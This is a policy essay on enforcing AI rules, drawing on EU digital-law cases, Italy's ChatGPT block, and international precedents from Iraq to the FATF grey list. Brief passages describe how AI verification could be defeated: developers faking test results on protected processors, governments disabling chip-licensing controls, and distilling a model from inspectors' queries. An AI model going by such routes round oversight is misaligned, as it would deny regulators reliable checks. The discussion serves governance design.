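No provider has yet paid a fine or received an order under the AI Act's rules on models, so the best evidence on enforcement comes from other EU laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes very large online platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest technology companies can use their market power, much as competition law does. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's privacy law.

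| Company | Law | Opened | Outcome | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | DSA | April 2024 | Removed a feature from the EU, August 2024 | 3 to 4 |
| Apple | DMA | March 2024 | €500 million fine, April 2025 | 13 |
| X | DSA | December 2023 | €120 million fine, December 2025 | 24 |
| Microsoft | Competition law | July 2023 | Binding commitments, September 2025 | 26 |
| AliExpress | DSA | March 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 | 28 |
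| Meta | DSA | April 2024 | Binding commitments, November 2026 | 31 |
| TikTok | GDPR | September 2021 | €530 million fine, May 2025 | 44 |
| Google | Competition law | June 2021 | €2.95 billion fine, September 2025 | 51 |

Most of these cases took two years or more. The Commission is active in the early stages, and in 2024 it sent about 100 requests for information under the DSA and opened nine formal proceedings (Euronews, 2025). But an AI case that opened in January 2027 and took as long as the AliExpress case would end in May 2029, and by then the provider would probably have replaced the model several times.

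A case can continue after the fine. According to the Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026), AliExpress had until 20 October 2026 to submit a plan for fixing its failures. A board of national regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission had another month to decide. The Commission might therefore not settle what AliExpress must change until late December, 33 months after the case opened. AliExpress has reportedly said it will appeal, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026).

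The Commission got part of what it wanted from AliExpress sooner by splitting the case. In June 2025 it accepted binding promises from the company on some of its concerns, including how the platform detects certain risky products, and continued to investigate the rest (the European Commission's *Commission makes AliExpress’ commitments under the Digital Services Act binding* (2025)). An AI case could work the same way. A provider might promise to secure its test environments within weeks, while the dispute over whether it broke the law continued for years.

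The fastest result came when the Commission told TikTok in April 2024 that it intended to suspend a feature that rewarded people for watching videos, using the DSA's explicit power to order interim measures. TikTok itself suspended the feature within days, and in August it committed to withdraw it from the EU permanently (Cullen International, 2024). The feature was new and TikTok could easily do without it, so a company might fight much harder for its best AI model. Still, the case suggests that a credible interim power is more useful than a large fine several years later.

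Changes in conduct are harder to measure than fines. After a €200 million fine under the DSA, the online marketplace Temu agreed to five measures. The measures described in the Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) are mostly promises to study the problem: a risk analysis, better measurements, and a review of how its recommendations may spread illegal goods. Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment. Meta's commitments of 30 November 2026 are more concrete. Meta has four months to make it easier for people to report illegal content and challenge its decisions on Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Three days later, the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta on a separate issue, scam advertisements.

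Fines have also been far below the legal maximum. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the DMA, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The DMA allows fines of up to 10 percent of turnover. By Lawfare's figures, 3 percent of the turnover of Google's parent company is more than €9 billion, so the maximum was above €30 billion and the fine was less than 3 percent of it. If the Commission were equally lenient under the AI Act, the company with €30 billion in turnover would pay less than €27 million of a possible €900 million. The first AI fines may well be low, since the Commission reduced AliExpress's fine partly because the DSA was fairly new.

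The Commission also does not always keep the fines it imposes. A company that appeals can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying, and if the company has paid and wins, the Commission must return the money. The Commission had to repay Intel a €1.06 billion competition fine from 2009 after an EU court annulled it in 2022. Collection is even slower under the GDPR in Ireland, where many technology companies have their European headquarters. The Irish regulator has imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2020 but has collected only a small part, because companies have challenged most of the largest fines in court.

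These are reasons for the Commission to use its quicker powers first. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The six months end in early February 2027. The Commission could not impose a fine by then, but it could test a model or require a specific fix.

### What withdrawal can achieve

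A maker withdraws a product by no longer supplying it, and recalls it by taking it back from people who already have it or disabling it. If a model runs on the provider's own computers, the provider can do both within a few hours by refusing requests from European accounts.

Italy has already shown that this is possible. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, acting under the GDPR, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data. The urgent order changed the product in a month, while most of the cases in the table took years.

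People could also get around the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the platform GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools that hide a person's location rose at the same time. Withdrawal would still end most commercial use, because most companies would not build a product on a model they had to reach through a disguised connection, but someone planning a crime would be willing to use one.

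Withdrawing a model is far less effective once its developer has published the weights. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's chatbot, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model and run it themselves. An EU order could make a developer delete the files from its own pages, but not from other people's computers. Article 93 also applies only to providers, so the Commission probably could not use it against a European hosting company that offered an unmodified copy. CCIA Europe warns that interim measures could be "technically unworkable" for open-source models. This warning is right about models already released, but an order issued before release could work well.

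The larger problem in the hospital case is that attackers don't have to be in Europe. If the Commission forced the model off the EU market, a criminal in Brazil could still use it against a hospital in Lyon, but the hospital's security team could no longer use it to find the weaknesses first. An order to fix the model would protect the hospital better if the provider applied the fix everywhere. The Commission can't require changes to what a company sells in Brazil, but many companies would rather maintain one version than two. Withdrawal is most useful as a threat to make the company fix the model, or when the danger comes from European customers using it, as when a model gives patients harmful medical advice.

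Much of the burden of withdrawing a model would fall on European users. A small company that built its booking software on the model would have to switch to another, test everything again and perhaps rewrite parts of it. If hundreds of firms relied on the same model, they would all have to do this at once. The Commission could limit the disruption by stopping sales to new customers first and giving existing ones, say, 60 days to move. In the hospital case, it could ban the hacking functions immediately but leave the rest of the model in use, with an exception for security teams whose identity the provider had checked.

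None of these compromises works for open weights, because the developer cannot switch off one function on someone else's computer. So the Commission has to decide before release whether such a model is safe enough. Its best warning is the notice a company must give when a model will cross the computing threshold. That notice need not include test results, so the AI Office would have to ask for them straight away.

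## Dealing with states that refuse

Inspectors who find that a country has broken a treaty can usually only report it. The IAEA, for example, can only make recommendations to the Security Council and to member states (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*). Other governments then have three main ways to pressure the country. They can ask the Security Council to order sanctions or force, shut the country out of trade or markets, or get permission from the World Trade Organization (WTO) to raise tariffs on its goods. Each has worked at least once, mostly against countries that were weak, isolated or dependent on trade.

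### Iraq: inspections after a defeat

The Security Council went furthest in Iraq. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait, the Council adopted Resolution 687. It required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors check that it had done so. Trade sanctions imposed the year before would stay in place until Iraq complied. All five permanent members voted in favour.

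Iraq obstructed the inspectors from the start. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium. In September Iraqi officials trapped 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the nuclear weapons programme. The inspectors still supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 48 missiles before they left in December 1998, just ahead of American and British air strikes.

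Iraq then kept inspectors out for four years, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded without new authorisation from the Council. American investigators found no stockpiles because Iraq had destroyed most of its remaining weapons in 1991. Iraq had not kept proof that others would believe, and it never convinced the United States that it had complied. The pressure had disarmed Iraq, but this had required a military defeat and sanctions that impoverished ordinary Iraqis.

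### North Korea: leaving the treaty

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The next year North Korea refused a special inspection and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council only called on it to reconsider, and China abstained. A 1994 deal with the United States did more, freezing North Korea's known plutonium production for eight years in return for fuel oil and the promise of two reactors.

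The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already given all but one day of that notice in 1993. The IAEA reported the matter to the Council in February 2003. China and Russia opposed sanctions, and the Council imposed none until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test. The Council's later sanctions were much tougher, but North Korea had tested five more bombs by 2017.

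Even the monitoring of those sanctions has since lost its UN mandate. Russia used its veto in 2024 to end the panel of experts that reported on violations. *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran* (Kenyon, 2026) notes that the panel had documented violations by Russia itself. Later that year, the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team, which can publish its findings but has no authority from the UN.

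North Korea used the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to get nuclear technology and then left it. An AI treaty could make that harder by requiring a country that leaves to give up the chips and models it obtained as a member. But suppliers would need some way to disable the chips from abroad, because a government that has just expelled inspectors is unlikely to return the chips.

### Syria: a veto against the investigators

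A sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and the Security Council endorsed the plan unanimously. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by June 2014 it had shipped out the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. This was the Council's best result in the four cases, and it came when Russia, Syria's protector, also wanted the deal.

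Syria had kept some of its weapons. In 2017 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for another sarin attack, at Khan Shaykhun. That year Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks, and Russia then vetoed the extension of the team's mandate three times in less than a month.

OPCW members partly got around the veto. In 2018 they voted to let the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks, which didn't require Security Council approval. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. This embarrassed the Syrian government but did it little harm, and stronger measures remained blocked in the Security Council. Syria began to cooperate seriously only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

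An AI inspectorate could protect itself in the same way if its founding treaty gave it the right to investigate and publicly name offenders. A permanent member of the UN Security Council could then block punishment, but it couldn't stop the inspectorate from reaching and publishing a finding.

### Iran: sanctions that came back automatically

The IAEA's board first reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, after inspectors investigated a secret nuclear programme. The Council imposed four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010, with Russia and China voting in favour. Separate American and European measures against Iran's banks and oil sales probably hurt Iran more. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and accepted far more inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed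 the agreed limits a year later.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal got around the veto with a procedure known as snapback. If any of the main countries in the deal reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, but it could not use its veto to block the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in 2025, and Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning.

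Russia and China could still block anything that needed their agreement. The sanctions came with a panel of experts to report violations, but Council members had to appoint it by consensus and failed to do so for a year, according to *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed the extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it. According to *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (Anadolu Agency, 2026), Russia said that the resolution behind the 2015 deal had expired in October 2025 and that the Council had no Iranian nuclear issue left to discuss. France replied that snapback had restored the older sanctions before that date. Drafters who borrow snapback for AI should therefore also make the monitors' appointment and funding automatic.

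Meanwhile, inspectors had lost access to much of Iran's nuclear programme. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). The board did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council again until 9 September 2026, for failing to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. Of the board's 35 members, 23 voted in favour, and China, Russia and Niger voted against, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The ABC article describes new sanctions as unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

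The referral has not reopened the sites. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said that it had shut inspectors out because of American and Israeli aggression (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

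Iran's explanation is self-serving, since its failure to answer questions about the uranium traces began long before the bombing. But the strikes did leave inspectors knowing less about the uranium than before. Brundage argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that trusted inspectors are not enough to prevent a crisis, since hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran and the bombing happened anyway. The Iranian case also counts against the last resort in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which is to attack the facilities of a country that tries to build superintelligence. An attack might destroy a data centre, but the government could copy the model elsewhere and would have an excuse for never admitting inspectors again.

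### Trade bans: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in fridges and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Negotiators worried that factories would move to countries that had not joined, so members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. Members also banned imports of products that contained the gases, such as fridges and air conditioners. A country that refused to sign could still avoid these bans by showing that it obeyed the protocol's limits.

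The ban became more powerful as membership grew. A country outside the treaty could ignore a dozen members, but once most of its customers had joined, staying out meant losing them. South Korea, which exported cars and electronics, joined in 1992, and according to several accounts the trade rules were a main reason. China and India held out for money and joined after members set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every UN member has now joined the treaty.

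The Montreal Protocol worked even on a permanent member of the Security Council. Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties to the protocol restricted its CFC exports, foreign donors helped pay to close the factories, and production stopped by the end of 2000. Russia had no veto over these measures. It also had little to lose, because substitutes existed and few people thought CFCs would decide the balance of power.

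An AI treaty could ban sales of advanced chips to non-members and purchases of AI services from them. The chip ban would be easier to enforce, because customs officers can look for chips and few countries make the best ones. But advanced AI has no real equivalent of the CFC substitute, and a government that believes AI will make it rich or safe would be giving up much more than countries did when they gave up CFCs.

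### Aviation audits and the financial grey list

Trager and colleagues want AI regulators to face audits like those in aviation. Aviation audits have changed how at least one country behaves. In January 2015 auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization found that Thailand's regulator had licensed airlines without checking them properly, and the organisation warned its members. Within about two months, Japan and South Korea had stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. The United States lowered Thailand's safety rating in December, which barred Thai airlines from starting new services to the United States.

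Thailand created a new regulator and examined its airlines again, and the auditors withdrew their warning in October 2017. The United States did not restore the higher rating until 2025.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does something similar for money. The G7 governments set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members and no founding treaty, but more than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow its standards. Teams of experts from other countries assess each country's compliance. A country with bad results normally gets a year to improve, and if it doesn't, the FATF may place it on the "grey list" with a list of tasks to complete. The FATF goes further with countries on its "black list", which has included Iran and North Korea for years, and calls on members to take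 countermeasures against them.

The grey list itself imposes no penalty. Banks, however, face large fines if they handle criminal money, so they ask more questions about payments from a listed country, charge more or stop doing business there. Researchers have tried to measure the cost:

- Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP.
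- Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki looked at international bank payments in 2016. They found that listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad.
- Naafey Sardar, an economist writing for the Pakistani think tank Tabadlab, estimated that listing cost Pakistan about $38 billion in output between 2008 and 2019.

These figures are all uncertain and measure different things. Countries are often listed when their governments are already in trouble, so investors might have left anyway. A fall in capital inflows is also not the same as a fall in income. Still, governments act as though the list hurts. After it was listed in June 2018, Pakistan worked through 34 tasks, changed its laws and jailed Hafiz Saeed, whom India and the United States blame for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. It left the list in October 2022.

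The FATF has been much more lenient with powerful countries. It has never grey-listed a member of the G7. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list in the following two years, although Ukraine repeatedly asked it to. The FATF decides by consensus, so countries friendly to Russia could block a listing.

An AI version would need an equivalent of the banks. Making companies liable for harm that results from selling chips or renting out computing power to a listed country would give them a strong reason to check their customers or avoid the country. Without such liability, the list would only be public criticism.

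### Retaliation at the World Trade Organization

The WTO's members can take each other to its panels for breaking trade rules. If a country loses and doesn't change its policy within a reasonable time, the winner can ask to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. The request succeeds unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so no country has a veto. Arbitrators limit the new tariffs to the trade harm the offence is causing.

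Trade retaliation has led even the United States to change its law. In 2002 WTO arbitrators allowed the EU to retaliate against $4 billion of American exports a year over a US tax break for exporters. The EU began in March 2004 with an extra tariff of 5 percent and raised it by one percentage point a month, which gave American exporters a growing reason to complain to Congress. Congress repealed the tax break that October, when the tariff had reached 12 percent.

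Trade retaliation works much less well for small countries. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American limits on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. That was far too little to matter to the United States, and tariffs on American goods would mainly have hurt Antigua's own shoppers. The arbitrators let it suspend American copyrights and patents instead, but it never did, and the United States kept its limits.

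The loser of a WTO case can now avoid retaliation by appealing. The WTO's Appellate Body needs three judges to hear an appeal. The United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, complaining that the judges went beyond their powers, and since December 2019 there have been too few judges, so an appealed case goes no further. Indonesia appealed in 2022 after losing to the EU over its ban on exporting nickel ore. The EU, China and others, but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves. The EU has also given itself the power to retaliate when an opponent outside that group appeals to the Appellate Body while it cannot hear cases.

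Countries could not use WTO retaliation against a state that refuses an AI inspection, because refusing breaks no trade rule. An AI treaty would need its own system of retaliation, and the WTO's method of basing the penalty on harm to trade would fit poorly. An uninspected training run does no measurable harm to trade until something goes wrong, so the permitted tariff would be zero until then. Tariffs that rise on a fixed monthly schedule, like those the EU imposed on US goods in 2004, would suit AI better.

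Countries that punished a refusal could also face complaints at the WTO. A ban on selling chips to one WTO member would normally break the rules against singling countries out. The rules make exceptions for essential security interests and for measures that the Security Council has ordered, but in 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could review whether a country was using the security exception properly. Members of an AI treaty should agree in writing not to challenge each other's penalties, although this would not bind countries outside the treaty.

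### What 224 studies of treaties found

In 2022, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a synthesis of research on whether treaties work, by a team that included Mathieu Poirier and Steven Hoffman. The team searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects quantitatively. About 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with Poirier.

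The studies measured very different things, such as child labour, pollution and trade. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic:

Z = estimated effect ÷ standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. A Z-statistic above about 2 means chance is an unlikely explanation for the result.

Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea or security. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed to help in these areas. Poirier defines an enforcement mechanism as the possibility of a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, gives financial sanctions and expulsion as examples. Procedures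 for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort" without enforcement.

This finding is a reason to doubt an AI treaty that offers only inspections and reports, but it may not show that penalties make governments comply. Governments choose which treaties to join and which penalties to accept, and they may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to obey. The penalties would then be a sign of their commitment, not the cause of their compliance. The same problem could affect the finding that treaties negotiated by fewer countries work better.

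A Z-statistic also doesn't measure how large an effect is. If two studies both found that a treaty cut pollution by 2 percent, but one had a hundred times as much data, that study's Z-statistic would be about ten times higher. And some treaties are nearly impossible to study this way. The synthesis associates the Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour, but almost every country has ratified that convention, so researchers have few countries that haven't to compare them with.

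Averages can also hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, or treaties that kept a bad situation from getting worse. The synthesis gives drafters good reason not to assume a treaty will work, but it is fairly weak evidence about which clause would make one work. The country cases also suggest that enforcement helps, since Thailand and Pakistan both changed their conduct when refusing became expensive.

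### A country that turns inspectors away from a training run

Suppose a treaty lets inspectors examine any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and a member refuses to admit them on the day such a run begins. It has 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40 percent of their full speed. In a week they perform:

20,000 × 6.25 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 = 5 × 10²⁴ operations

The run would therefore finish in 20 weeks. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran more than ten months after the IAEA's first report on the country, and on North Korea after 44 months. A penalty that starts after the refusal will probably come too late to stop this run, though it may still deter the next one.

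| Who refuses | Security Council | Exclusion from trade and markets | Authorised tariffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small state that imports its chips | Possible if no permanent member protects it, but slow | Strong, especially a halt to chips and computing services | Strong only if large economies join in |
| A state that supplies chips or the machines to make them | Unlikely, since most are American allies | Painful for both sides | Moderate, with a risk of counter-measures |
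| A permanent member | Its own veto blocks it | Weak against the United States or China, stronger against Britain or France | Some effect, but a trade war is likely |

**A small state** would be the easiest to pressure into complying. Its 20,000 chips would have cost about $600 million. If an AI grey list had the effect that Kida and Paetzold estimate for the financial grey list, a country with a GDP of $100 billion would lose $7.6 billion of capital inflows a year, more than ten times the cost of the chips. If a foreign company owned the data centre, the company's home government could order it to let inspectors in, perhaps within days.

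Stopping chip exports would not switch off chips that are already installed. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want controls that work before a breach, and compare them to taking tax out of wages before employees are paid. One of their examples is "offline licensing", in which a chip stops working after a set amount of computing unless its owner enters a new licence. If each licence covered four weeks, a country that refused inspectors could complete at most a fifth of its training run. They accept that such hardware is not ready, and a capable government might find a way to disable it.

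**A chip-supplying state** could retaliate. Brundage notes that the supply chain has only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's best chips, and only one ASML, the Dutch company whose machines TSMC depends on. Because neither company can be replaced, either government would have a good deal of protection. In autumn 2025 the Netherlands took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers warned within weeks that they would have to stop production, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia's chips are cheap, and a halt in the supply of advanced ones would be far more disruptive.

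No supplier controls the whole chip supply chain. Taiwan needs Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software, so the other suppliers could put pressure on it together, though this would badly hurt them too. The Netherlands and Taiwan also present legal complications. The Netherlands belongs to the EU, which has a single trade policy, so a tariff on Dutch goods would in practice start a dispute with all 27 members. Taiwan belongs to the WTO but not to the UN, and China would object to its joining a UN treaty as a state. The treaty would have a serious gap without the main chip manufacturer, so its drafters would need a form of membership like the WTO's, which is open to separate customs territories.

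A permanent member could veto any action by the Security Council, but some permanent members would be more exposed to pressure outside the Council than others. Britain and France import their advanced chips and depend on foreign markets, so they would be about as exposed as other medium-sized economies. If a French company sold the model in the EU, the European Commission could demand access to it even if France vetoed action by the Council.

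The United States and China are much harder to pressure. In spring 2025 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China raised its own to 125 percent and restricted exports of rare-earth metals that American factories needed. They agreed to a truce within weeks, because each could hurt the other badly but not dictate terms. American limits on chip sales to China, which began in October 2022, have made it harder for Chinese companies to train large models but have not led China to accept any inspections.

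Other countries could refuse to buy the uninspected model, as the EU can under its own law. That would cost an American company a lot of revenue, but it would matter less to a government that wanted the model for its army or intelligence services. Using military force against a nuclear power would be far more dangerous than most training runs.

The remaining option is for the other side to stop cooperating too. When Russia refused American nuclear inspections in 2022 and suspended the New START treaty the following year, the United States stopped sharing data about its own missiles and barred Russian inspectors in return. Inspections had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026. An AI agreement between the United States and China would depend on the same threat, so it should specify in advance what each may do if the other shuts inspectors out. For instance, the country shut out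 might have to wait 30 days and offer talks before starting a large run of its own. The wait would give both governments a last chance to settle the dispute before they began to race.

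## Sovereignty objections and the replies

Governments that keep inspectors out usually appeal to sovereignty, a state's right to run its own affairs. They may object to outsiders controlling a technology their army depends on, or they may fear spies, laws made in Brussels, or rules that would keep them poor. Some of these objections can defeat a proposal, but drafters can answer others by changing the design.

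### The American refusal

The national security objection is that if AI is going to decide wars and economic rivalries, a country that lets an international body limit its AI gives part of its defence to officials its voters can't remove, some of them from rival countries. The US government makes this objection most bluntly. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," Michael Kratsios of the White House told the Security Council on 24 September 2025, according to a United Nations transcript. He also argued that heavy regulation concentrates power and so makes tyranny more likely.

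American officials have since objected even to UN bodies that have no power. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on appointing the UN's scientific panel and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. The American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). She also said that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" (Star Tribune, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*). The same month, Kratsios said that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

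The United States then took the argument to the G20, where it set out to persuade members before their December 2026 summit in Miami not to create any new institutions for governing AI (The Next Web's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). On 19 November, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026)). Business Standard's headline, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), uses "robust" instead of "globalist". The difference matters because a president who opposes only globalist rules could still accept strict American ones.

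One reply is that nobody can force inspections on the United States, so the objection is mostly to a power the UN could never get without American consent.

A better reply is that most countries already live with outside control of AI, exercised by the United States. In early summer 2026, according to PassBlue, an American export-control order took Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone. Two weeks later, the US Commerce Department let about a hundred American institutions use it again. A hospital in Spain, for example, had no say in either decision. American officials therefore accept government restrictions on dangerous models, provided their own government imposes them.

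American officials are also more open to cooperating on specific dangers than to accepting international institutions. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to working with other countries on some security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). A body led by the United States, such as the one OpenAI has proposed, might suit them better than a UN agency. The American position has changed before. In 2024 the United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus.

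*A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) proposes an organisation designed to avoid the sovereignty objection. It would deal only with catastrophic risks, leave out human rights and other values that divide governments, and give states a veto over its basic standards. Companies that connect advanced models to other software would sign a contract with the organisation, and could lose their access keys if they broke the terms. Member states would handle enforcement. This would leave national control almost intact, but each state could protect its own companies. The scheme also would not reach a model that someone had downloaded and was running privately.

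No design is likely to open military AI to international audit or restriction, because the US government won't accept limits from the UN that it rejects from American suppliers. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products, according to Tanner and colleagues. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* traces this to a dispute in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its own use of AI.

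### Inspectors as spies

Governments and companies also fear that inspectors with enough access to evaluate a model could steal it. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, states that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Trager and colleagues also expect secrets to leak from international inspections of American companies.

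In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. For years, Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying. Many of them were on loan from their governments, so the UN staffed the next inspectorate with its own employees. An AI inspectorate should employ its own inspectors from the start, although this would not rule out spying.

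How much an inspector could steal depends on the check, and the main danger is access to the model's weights. Counting chips reveals how many a company has and perhaps how it arranges them. An inspector who only questions a model through an ordinary connection could train an imitation on its answers, but would need a great many of them. DeepSeek trained smaller copies of its R1 model on about 800,000 examples, and a test of 3,000 questions would supply less than half a percent of that, so a cap on the number of questions would protect the company fairly well.

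Running the tests inside a protected processor would in principle hide the weights from inspectors. But in October 2025 researchers showed that, with physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment, they could break the protection on leading Intel and AMD processors. A dishonest inspector could therefore steal the weights if the machine were in the inspectorate's building, and the developer could fake the result if it were in the developer's building. A government worried mainly about theft should prefer to keep the machine in the developer's building and ask inspectors to accept some risk of cheating.

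AI companies already show secrets to outsiders they trust. According to Tanner and colleagues, five leading American developers have agreed to let a US government centre test their models, some of them before release. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to models before release. So the secrecy objection is about who does the inspecting. It is a very good reason not to give American weights to a Chinese inspector, or Chinese weights to an American one, but a poor reason to refuse to let inspectors count chips.

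### Brussels as the world's regulator

The US government and many technology companies object that the EU makes rules for people who have no vote there. A company might train a model in Texas and sell it mostly to Americans, yet have to change it to satisfy officials in Brussels. If it then sold the changed version everywhere, EU law would also affect the product that users in Ohio and Brazil get.

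The EU replies that the company chose to sell in Europe. The AI Act applies to a model when its provider puts it on the EU market, so a provider that stays out has no obligations to the Commission. The Act covers AI systems more broadly, because it also applies when people in the EU use their output. If a Dutch company hired an Indian firm to rank job applicants using AI run in Mumbai, the Indian firm could have duties under the Act once the high-risk rules start to apply.

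Most large markets impose rules on foreign companies that do business with them. American inspectors visit drug factories in India because those factories export to the United States. The US government also restricts what foreign companies can do with AI hardware. In November 2026, Business Standard reported that it had moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips. These practices make it hard for American officials to argue that regulating companies abroad is wrong in principle.

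The EU's answer to the sovereignty objection gets weaker the earlier the Act's duties begin. If the Act applied from the start of training, it could cover a model that nobody had offered to Europeans. Drafters could limit the early duties to companies that already sell a large model in the EU or say they plan to.

### How far the "Brussels effect" goes

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's power to set standards outside its borders. Companies follow an EU rule worldwide when the market is too big to leave and a single version costs less than two. Apple moved all its new iPhones to USB-C in 2023 because of an EU law. But when another EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores, the company did so only in Europe, since software is easy to vary by country.

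The EU duties that matter most for catastrophic risks, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and preventing theft of their weights, are also the most likely to have effects outside Europe. A company trains a model once and guards one set of weights, so these duties would probably protect users everywhere. Rules on filters, warning labels and sales bans may affect only Europe, because a company can easily limit those measures to European accounts.

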